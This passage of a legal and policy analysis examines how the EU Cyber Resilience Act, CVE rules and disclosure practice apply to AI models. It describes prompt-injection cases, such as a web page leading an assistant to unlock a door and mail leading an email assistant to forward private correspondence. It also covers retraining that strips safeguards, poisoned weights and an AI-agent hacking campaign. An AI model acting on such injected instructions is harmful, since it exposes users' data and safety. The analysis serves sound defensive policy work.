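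It is also hard to say when a free release is monetised, because many companies that publish weights also sell access to hosted models. The guidance on community versions suggests that the free weights are not monetised, since a company can sell one version of its software and still be only a steward for the free one. One could instead argue that the company monetises the weights indirectly, because they attract customers to the paid service. If the weights are open-source software, the comparison with community versions seems better, at least where people can use the weights without the paid service. A company that publishes a model once and then abandons it might not be a steward, since it provides no systematic support.

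### Products built on someone else's model

The duties apply much more clearly to a company that builds a downloaded model into an appliance. Suppose it sells a home voice assistant that runs an open-weight model on a chip inside the device. The device is plainly a product with digital elements, and the company is its manufacturer. The vulnerability-handling duties cover the whole product, including components that others made.

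Before it uses the model, the company must exercise due diligence so that the model does not compromise the security of the device. The recitals suggest several ways to do this:

- check whether the component has a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements
- look at its history of security updates
- search public vulnerability databases for it
- carry out extra security tests.

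CE markings, update histories and vulnerability databases will often reveal little about an open-weight model. Its developer may have no duty to obtain a CE marking, and may publish new models rather than update old ones. A vulnerability database may list errors in the code that runs the model but no ways around its safeguards. A company using the model would therefore have to rely mainly on its own tests. The Commission can set up voluntary programmes to assess the security of open-source software, and these could help if they covered models.

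Integrators are responsible for their own product, but Orrick stresses that this does not make them responsible for whether an open-source component complies with the CRA by itself. The distinction has limited effect, because a flaw in an AI model is usually also a flaw in the device that contains it.

When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13 requires it to report the vulnerability to whoever makes or maintains that component. It must also fix the problem in its own product and, if it has developed a modification to do so, share the relevant code or documentation. Suppose the company discovers that a prompt injection on a web page can make its assistant unlock the front door, and that this counts as a vulnerability. It would have to tell the model's developer about the weakness. If it fixed the problem by requiring a spoken confirmation before the door opens, it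 would also have to share that fix.

Passing a fix back in this way works well for ordinary open-source code, because the maintainers can add it to the next version for everyone, but it may work less well for a model. The confirmation step protects this device without changing the model. If the company has trained the model further, it can share its training examples or the new weights, but these are adapted to its own device and may make the model worse at other tasks. The developer also has no obligation under Article 13 to use them if it is not itself a manufacturer. If weights are not software, they do not meet the CRA's definition of a component, so the duty to report upstream might not apply, although the duty to fix the device would remain.

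Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on rented computers. If it offered an assistant built on them in its app in the EU, the assistant would probably be remote processing that Airbnb had developed for its own product. Airbnb would then have to handle the assistant's vulnerabilities, even though Alibaba trained the original model. If guests could reach the assistant only through a website, the CRA would not apply.

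### When further training makes someone a manufacturer

People often train open-weight models further and pass on the result, known as a derivative model. Under Article 22, anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties. Substantial modifications include changes to a product's purpose and changes that affect its security. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, security changes are judged by their effect on risk, regardless of size.

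A security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it alters how the product performs. This should cover a developer that trains its own model to resist a new jailbreak. But a company that turns a general model into a program that advises patients, and sells it for download, has changed the model's purpose. Even training a model to write in a company's house style could be a substantial modification if it increases the risk. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that ordinary training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the company would have to test whether its training had done so.

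Modifiers are responsible only for the part of the product that they changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole. This limit helps someone who replaces one module in a conventional program more than someone who trains a model further. Further training can alter weights throughout the model, and it is hard to show that its other behavior is unchanged.

The CRA defines a substantial modification as a change to a product that is already on the market. If a model started as a free download and its original developer never placed the weights on the market, a company that sells a derivative does not seem to fall under Article 22. The company would instead be an ordinary manufacturer, responsible for the whole product, because it developed the product and markets it under its own name.

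The duty covers only people who supply their model commercially. A business that trains a model on its own documents and uses it only internally is outside the CRA because it has not made the model available to anyone. A private individual who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result for free is also outside the CRA, provided they do not monetise it in other ways. Models that people have deliberately made more dangerous may therefore be among those the law is least likely to cover.

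### High-risk AI systems

Some AI products must comply with both the CRA and the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk system is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the CRA's requirements for both the product and the handling of its vulnerabilities, and if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The manufacturer must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

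The risk assessment for such a product must cover attempts by unauthorised people to change how the AI system behaves. The recitals mention data poisoning and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause model errors. Manufacturers must also consider risks to fundamental rights where relevant. Assessors normally follow the AI Act's procedure. The CRA's procedure applies to cybersecurity instead if the CRA classes the product as important or critical and the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess its own product.

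Article 12 applies only to products that the CRA covers. The provider of a high-risk system that customers use only through a browser cannot rely on Article 12, so it must prove the system's security directly under the AI Act.

### Coverage and control

The CRA's duties mostly apply to copies of software that users hold, or to services that those copies need. This makes sense for conventional software, because the operator of a web service often has its own commercial reason to fix it. Rules on distributing updates or keeping them available for ten years would have little effect on a service that nobody installs.

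The CRA does not require a company that offers a chatbot only on its website to correct a dangerous flaw, even though the company could do so more easily than almost any manufacturer the CRA covers. NIS2 fills only part of this gap. If lawmakers wanted a repair duty for AI, it would be easiest to impose on served models, but they would need a different test for what the law covers.

With open-weight models, by contrast, users hold the copies, as the CRA expects, but the developer may have only a steward's duties or none. Even if it had more duties, it could not replace those copies. The full duty most clearly applies to an integrator that sells a finished product. The integrator can update its own devices, but it may know far less about the model inside them than the developer who trained it.

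## Whether a failed AI safeguard is a vulnerability

A company that the CRA treats as a manufacturer must handle the vulnerabilities in its product, which is narrower than preventing all the harm the product could do. An attacker might trick an AI assistant into leaking someone's email, and another person might persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Both would have got around a safeguard, but the CRA might require a repair only in the first case.

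### Definitions in law and in AI research

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It is an "exploitable vulnerability" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. It is an "actively exploited vulnerability" if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system "without permission of the system owner". The duty to handle vulnerabilities applies to all of them, but the duty to report them to the authorities applies only to those that are actively exploited.

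The term "cyber threat" comes from an older law, the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The consolidated text (European Union, 2025) defines it as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems, their users "and other persons". "Other persons" might include the victims of a weapon made with a chatbot's help.

However, the CRA defines cybersecurity risk by the loss or disruption that an incident could cause, and it takes the meaning of "incident" from the NIS2 Directive. That directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, as Springlex's *Article 6 Definitions* shows. A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may endanger many people without any such event. So even if an authority called the jailbreak a vulnerability, it might struggle to identify a cybersecurity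 risk that the manufacturer had to reduce.

AI researchers use broader terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reporting AI flaws and defines four terms, two of which mean almost the same thing.

| Term | Meaning in the CRA | Meaning in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness of a product that a cyber threat can exploit | Conditions that may lead to an incident, as security professionals use the term |
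| Hazard | Not defined | Conditions that may lead to an incident, as safety engineers use the term |
| Flaw | Not defined separately | Conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects |
| Incident | An event that compromises data or services | A real event that has caused harm, a loss or a policy violation |

If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm and the user does so, that is an incident by the AI researchers' definition. It is probably not an incident under the CRA if the service worked normally and no data leaked.

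The researchers' definition of a flaw closely follows one from software security. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue that lists the WinRAR flaw, and it authorises organisations, often software makers, to number new entries. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". FLARE-AI's definition also includes policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Much of the disagreement about jailbreaks is therefore about whether a developer's rule against dangerous answers is a security policy.

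### When the owner is not the victim

The phrase "without permission of the system owner" fits cases where the owner is the victim, such as the WinRAR flaw, which lets a stranger's archive corrupt the memory of the owner's computer. But someone who runs downloaded model weights at home to plan an attack owns the system and permits its use. On a literal reading, this isn't active exploitation, even if the attack harms many other people.

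The phrase fits a served model somewhat better. The developer usually owns the system, and a user who jailbreaks it has permission to use the service but not to use it in that way. The CRA's recitals also describe active exploitation as a security breach affecting the manufacturer's users or anyone else, so outsiders can be victims. However, there must still be a security breach, and the recitals give weaknesses in identification and authentication as examples. If a hacker steals patient records through a faulty hospital router, the patients are clearly victims of a security breach, even though they don't own the router. Harmful advice from a model is much harder to describe as a security breach.

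The basic definition of a vulnerability does not mention the owner's permission, so the phrase limits the reporting duty more than the repair duty. But neither definition clearly covers misuse. The CRA defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes foreseeable human behaviour that conflicts with a product's intended purpose, but its definition of a vulnerability does not refer to such misuse.

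### Five test cases

Malicious code inside a model file is the easiest case. Some file formats can store program code alongside the weights that runs when the model is loaded. An attacker can publish a useful-looking model that takes over the computers of people who load it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes this problem to insecure formats and the software that loads them, since converting the model to a safe format removes the risk. The loading software has a vulnerability under the CRA, whether or not weights count as software. The malicious file is better described as an attack, but if a manufacturer unknowingly includes it in its own product, that product is vulnerable too.

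A prompt injection against an email assistant is also a vulnerability. Suppose the assistant can read incoming mail and send replies. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, and it forwards the user's private correspondence to the attacker. The product has failed to keep data confidential, and its user is the victim. The CVE catalogue already contains similar cases. One entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a page where developers discuss a bug or task. Another entry, from August 2026 and reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could make an AI agent run code without the human consent that the software normally requires. Amazon fixed this in version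 0.8.5.

It is less clear whether the model inside the email assistant is vulnerable by itself. The same model would have no email to leak if it ran in an ordinary chat window. The standard description of this type of weakness, given in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, attributes it to the way a product constructs its prompts, so that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. The assistant's manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, so it does not have to settle whether the model alone is vulnerable.

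The hardest case is a user who gets dangerous help from a hosted model. One argument for calling this a vulnerability is that the developer built a safeguard to prevent it, and the safeguard failed. By contrast, a messaging app that criminals use to plan a robbery was never designed to stop them. The argument is strongest when a jailbreak helps with a cyberattack, since the definition of a cyber threat expressly includes harm to computer systems.

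A jailbreak is probably not a vulnerability under the CRA, because it does not itself compromise any data or service. If the user then breaks into a company's network, the attack exploits a weakness in that network, not in the chatbot. The CRA's definition of cybersecurity risk also suggests that lawmakers had failures of data and services in mind. A court might still treat a jailbreak that yields help with cyberattacks as a vulnerability, but it is less likely to do so for one that yields instructions for a physical weapon.

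An owner who retrains downloaded weights to remove the model's refusals does not exploit a vulnerability either. They are entitled to change their own copy, and the change does what they want. Similarly, under the CVE rules, the result of a settings change should not count as a vulnerability if an authorised user made the change and it is well documented or commonly understood. Retraining goes further than changing a setting, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

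One could object that the CRA's definition includes any "susceptibility", which would cover a model that people can cheaply retrain to remove its safeguards. But under the CVE rules on physical attacks, taking a device apart does not normally reveal a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature against that attack or its maker claims that it can withstand it. By analogy, the case for calling the model vulnerable would be stronger if its developer had advertised that it resists such retraining. This would give developers an incentive to avoid the duty by making no such claims.

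The last case is a dangerous ability that people discover after release. Suppose researchers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, which its developer's tests had missed. Nobody has bypassed a safeguard. This is a hazard in FLARE-AI's terms but not a vulnerability under the CRA. The CVE rules accept that changes over time can create vulnerabilities, as when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure, but that example involves a protection that no longer works, and discovering a new ability does not mean that any protection has failed. A repair duty limited to vulnerabilities would therefore leave out one of the more serious problems that can emerge after release.

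### Why AI flaws are hard to record

Even when people agree that an AI system has a flaw, they may struggle to describe it in a way that others can check. WinRAR's error is at a definite place in the source code, and the right file triggers it reliably. But an AI model can answer the same request differently each time. If a bypass works in three out of ten attempts, someone who tries it twice has about an even chance of seeing it fail both times. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" for AI, argue that reports about machine learning models must therefore meet a threshold of statistical validity. A useful report would have to state how many times the tester tried the bypass and how many times it worked.

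A report of a failed safeguard would have to identify the system precisely. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model's version and whether the person reporting the failure used it through a website, an API or another company's product. But most of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text field.

AI flaws are hard to count because they lack a single faulty line of code. The CVE rules assign separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a maker can fix independently of each other. If a hundred differently worded requests get past the same refusal, it is unclear whether the model has one flaw or a hundred, because further training might block some wordings and not others. The rules recommend a single number when there is doubt. They also recommend separate numbers for products that do not share the vulnerable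 code, so a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models might need ten entries. NVIDIA argues that such entries would mostly repeat that AI models in general are open to this kind of attack, without helping anyone fix a particular model.

### What the CVE catalogue accepts

The CVE Program does not exclude AI from its catalogue. Numbering authorities must not base their decision solely on the type of technology, and if they cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, they should assign a number so that people can discuss the issue. But a vulnerability must have a security impact, which rules out many harmful AI answers. Under another rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Filters that look for harmful requests fit this description well, so the rule would probably exclude many jailbreaks.

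Prompt injection is more firmly established in the catalogue, but it still has few entries. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities under the weakness type for prompt injection, whereas a single Chrome release in November 2026 contained 204 security fixes. The figure of 29 may be an undercount, because some prompt injections may be listed under other types.

These entries usually name an application, not a model. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the Program, reports that a working group drafting advice on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models. NVIDIA defends this approach by comparing a model to a database. If a website lets strangers send commands to its database, the fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA's only exception is for models that someone deliberately poisoned during training. The poisoned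 weights are a specific file that users can identify and stop using, so a catalogue entry could help them.

The comparison works well for the email assistant but less well for refusals. A database has no built-in rule about which questions it should answer, whereas developers train models to refuse some requests and present this as a safety feature. When a model fails to refuse such a request, it is not working as its developer intended, even if it is still doing the same kind of calculation.

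OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (OpenAI, 2025). It asks people to report these through other channels. It also generally assigns no number to problems on its own servers, even if they are conventional security flaws. This makes some sense if the public CVE catalogue is meant to help users know what to update, but it leaves the catalogue with little about models that run on a supplier's servers. If a vulnerability is already public and a supplier such as OpenAI refuses to number it, or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level organisation in the CVE Program must decide whether it qualifies.

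Other companies make a similar distinction. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded particular problems.

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
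| Model extraction (copying a secret model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but it is fairly clear that companies most readily accept problems that threaten their customers' data or their own property. Their reasons for excluding other problems include a lack of demonstrable security impact, results that testers cannot reproduce, and flaws that the company cannot patch. Google also explained that a jailbreak only affects the "user's own session". This explanation, like the CRA's phrase about the system owner, leaves out people outside the conversation whom the user may later harm.

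### How severe is a jailbreak?

According to the notes of a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a catalogue entry confirms that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first. For ordinary software, security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, but there is no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that one is needed because nobody will ever eliminate jailbreaks completely, so developers have to choose which to deal with first.

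Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI systems, while Google assesses a problem's impact and probability. Because each company uses its own criteria, a "high" rating from one may not mean the same as a "high" from another.

Anthropic has proposed a shared scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It published the draft when it restored access to Fable 5 after the pause in June 2026, as reported in Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks and has four components:

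- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find out about it.

The sum of these scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other components.

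Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a model finds it today, the jailbreak scores zero, because every security scanner can already detect it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers gain much less from it today.

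Focusing on help that attackers cannot get elsewhere makes sense, but a repair duty based on this scale would shrink whenever a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Each developer could then cite the others as a reason to leave its own jailbreak unrepaired. The last component also has the odd effect that publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity, because a jailbreak scores zero on that component if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is already public.

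A shared scale would also help governments. The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and adjust its response accordingly. It would be better if someone other than the developer made that assessment, since the developer has less work to do when the rating is low.

### One broad category or separate ones

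Longpre and colleagues argue that a reporting system should accept every kind of flaw. People who discover a problem often cannot tell whether a company will classify it as a security flaw, a safety flaw or neither, and existing systems have conflicting rules. Google, for example, distinguishes four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw. People reporting one then answer a few questions, such as whether it has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Their answers determine what else they need to provide.

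Evidence also suggests that a narrow definition would miss much of the harm that people notice. Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with 320 reported AI incidents and found that the policies mostly addressed technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents concerned unsafe content. The incidents came from a public database to which journalists, users and researchers contribute. It may therefore overrepresent failures that attract attention, but the mismatch is still hard to dismiss.

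The main argument for separate categories is that the problems need different repairs and different judgements. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should not send private email to strangers, but people agree much less on which answers are too dangerous to give. Blocking those answers also affects people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as a security researcher who needs the same information about a software flaw as a criminal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable AI behaviour that others may dispute.

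These arguments can be reconciled, because accepting a report commits a company to much less than repairing the flaw. A broad category works well for reports, which can be sorted later, but it would work badly as the basis for a repair duty backed by fines of up to €15 million, because a manufacturer could not tell in advance which unwelcome answers it had to prevent. If lawmakers want developers to repair safeguards against misuse, they should define failures of those safeguards separately, by the harm each safeguard is meant to prevent, instead of broadening the word "vulnerability" to include them. These failures would also need different assessors, since a cybersecurity authority can test whether an assistant leaks email but would need a biologist to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a pathogen.

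## How finders and developers coordinate disclosure

The person who finds a flaw usually cannot fix it, and the developer may not know it exists. If the finder publishes the details at once, attackers can use them before there is a fix. If the finder tells only the developer, the developer may leave users exposed for years without anyone noticing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it and then publishes. The CRA requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy but does not specify the timing, so finders have set many of the deadlines.

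### From private report to publication

The finder checks that the flaw is real, writes instructions for reproducing it and sends them to the developer. The developer reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and starts work on a fix. Both sides keep the details confidential during this period, known as an embargo. When the fix is ready, the developer releases it and one or both of them publish a description, sometimes after giving users time to install the update. The description helps users judge how urgent the update is and helps other developers look for the same mistake in their own code.

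Securin and RARLAB did all of this for the WinRAR flaw in four weeks. Other cases need a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, because the developer does not answer, the two sides disagree or the flaw affects many companies. A coordinator generally cannot force a repair, but it knows whom to contact, and companies may take it more seriously than an unknown researcher. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers vulnerabilities Anthropic finds in other people's software with its Claude models. If the maintainers do not respond, Anthropic will now aim to involve a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

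### Why finders set deadlines

Without a deadline, the developer decides how long a vulnerability stays secret, and it has little reason to hurry while nobody else knows. Willis (2020) recalls that when Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, started in 2014, some repairs took more than six months. Willis also reports that the team regularly has "bug collisions", in which a real attacker had already found and used the same flaw. In such cases, secrecy leaves users uninformed and does not stop the attacker.

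Project Zero gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw and published it on schedule even if they had not. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) describes the dispute that followed when the team published unrepaired flaws in Microsoft's and Apple's software within two weeks of each other. The objection to this practice is serious, because publication also informs attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. But if the team extended the deadline for every company that missed it, companies would soon stop taking it seriously.

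From 2021, Project Zero gave developers 90 days to fix a vulnerability and users up to 30 more to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a simpler rule on 13 November. The team now publishes the details of a vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Under the 90-day rule, users have 80 days to install a fix released on day 10 before the details appear, but no time if the company releases it on the last day.

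Project Zero consulted the companies it reports to most often, and they raised three concerns. Cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would expose flaws while companies were still improving their processes. Companies might fix the flaws Project Zero found before more dangerous ones reported by others. Companies that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Reducing the deadline in stages helps with the first and third concerns, but companies will still have a reason to favour Project Zero's reports as long as other finders allow more time.

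Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too, but its policy differs from Project Zero's in several ways.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest |
| Extra wait for users to install a fix | None | 45 days before full technical details; 30 under the new policy |
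| Repairs that take unusually long | Rare exceptions | A timetable agreed with the supplier |

Project Zero ignores severity because a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. It dropped the extra wait because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting creates a false sense of secrecy. If Project Zero is right, Anthropic's 30-day wait will mainly hold back less capable attackers, which may still be useful.

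Both policies are more definite than the CRA's "without delay". The WinRAR and Chrome repairs would both just have met a 30-day deadline.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Project Zero's FAQ (2019) includes a running count of the vulnerabilities for which it has set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025 there were 2,131, and the team had published 95 of them without an available patch, so companies had fixed 95.5% in time. Together with the delays of more than six months in 2014, this suggests that deadlines speed up fixes, but it does not prove it because there is no comparison group. The companies might have become faster anyway as attacks increased and automatic updates spread, and a report from a famous team at Google probably gets more attention than most.

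Companies would have to fix many vulnerabilities faster to meet the 30-day rule. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that companies had resolved by 3 November. Half took 42 days or less, but only 19 took 30 days or less. If the 30-day rule had applied and companies had worked at the same speed, Project Zero would have published the other 38 before there was a fix. The maintainers of FreeType, an open-source program for displaying fonts, resolved four reports in four days or less, whereas the chip designer Imagination took between 84 and 101 days. Companies delivered six fixes between day 80 and day 90. Some may be working to the 90-day deadline, although regular release dates could produce the same pattern.

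Six further reports were overdue. Five concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and three of those five reports dated from March. A deadline evidently does not guarantee a fix, even when the finder and the developer work for the same company.

### When many suppliers share a flaw

Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, were design flaws in processors from several manufacturers that let one program read another's data. Operating system developers and large cloud companies had to change their software as well, so many people had to know the secret for months. Silvanovich lists the two flaws as rare exceptions to Project Zero's deadline. Outsiders noticed unexplained changes in Linux's public source code and began to guess the reason, so the companies published several days earlier than planned.

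A finder has to negotiate only one schedule when a flaw affects a single developer, but when it affects many, everybody else must wait for the slowest, and each additional company could leak the flaw. Somebody also has to decide who gets advance warning, and smaller companies that are left out learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

Often a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet included it. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce each report within about a week of making it. The announcement gives the supplier, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies further down the chain then know to expect a fix, and attackers learn very little.

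A leak can now do damage very quickly. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, cites Amazon's account of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that 70% of websites use. Word of the flaws leaked before the patch in October 2026, and attackers were trying them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch was available.

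### AI and the number of reports

AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, which has increased the number of reports and changed the value of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The data transfer tool curl receives more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024 (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026).

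Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, used to complain about false reports written with AI. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how these stopped being a problem in the spring, when the project was confirming about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. The difficulty now is that most reports are accurate but about trivial problems, and somebody still has to read them. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the remaining reports recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about.

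Anthropic's own figures also show that vulnerabilities are being reported faster than they are patched. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled to about 12%, but the number without one had tripled to almost 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check.

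Another 30,000 or so possible vulnerabilities had not been through outside review. Security firms had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, so many of the unreviewed ones are probably real too. Anthropic does not have enough people to check them all, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scanning service gets findings to maintainers faster, but it also leaves much of the checking to them, as curl's experience shows.

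*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but by either one most of the reported flaws remain open. VulnCheck also found that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which it presents as a failure of the programme. The rise also supports Anthropic's main reason for shorter deadlines, that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. In one case VulnCheck describes, the company AISLE discovered a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

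### From publication to attack

Attackers have also become faster. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its title from another figure in Rapid7's research. Silvanovich advises developers to assume that there is no time between a patch and the first attack, while calling this an imperfect model.

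AI explains only part of this speed, since Rapid7 saw it in 8% of the incidents it tracked. But Ezra and Zhang describe a late-August campaign in which one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack print-management software with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

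Most published flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. So the danger is concentrated in a few flaws, but users have very little time to patch those. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports Moody's finding that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

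Curl's maintainers have responded by giving up secrecy for less serious flaws. Since 26 October 2026, they have asked people to publicly report anything of low or medium severity, which covers more than 90% of submissions. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes, and that distributors such as Debian will be able to follow repairs earlier. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users have a fix, so curl still handles high and critical flaws in private.

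### Reporting flaws in AI models

Longpre and colleagues think the reporting of AI flaws is decades behind the reporting of software flaws. Their FLARE-AI system accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw. They compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and collectors of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

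Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed the finder to publish, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI had separate forms for security vulnerabilities and harmful content. The security form provided for both publication and coordination, but the harmful-content form provided for neither. A finder whose discovery does not count as a vulnerability may therefore get a weaker process.

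Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them. Those who do report may have to answer anywhere from seven to 53 questions. They often have to fill in several forms about the same flaw, because recipients do not usually pass reports on. There is little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Only CERT and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which a developer needs to know to set priorities.

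FLARE-AI is meant to solve the problem of duplicate forms. Its single form has six required questions and up to 30 in all, depending on the answers, and produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The finder can download the report and send it privately, or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the system suggests suitable recipients. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to its design, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it.

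This would make reports much easier to send, but a developer could still ignore them. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting flaws they had found earlier, and their comments led to clearer terms and better forms. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations, which is a significant gap because many of the open-weight models that companies build on come from China.

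### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty programme pays people for valid reports, as Google did when it paid $4,000 for the Chrome flaw. Some AI developers also offer bounties. OpenAI and Google run them for vulnerabilities in their AI products, and Anthropic expanded one for the safety of its models in 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a programme called 0DIN that accepts reports about any company's models. But company policies exclude jailbreaks more often than they accept them, so someone who finds one may have no obvious buyer except people who want to use it.

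Bounties can also discourage publication, because a company may pay only if the finder keeps quiet about the flaw. This condition is reasonable while the company is working on a repair. If it decides not to repair the flaw, the finder's silence only protects the company from bad publicity.

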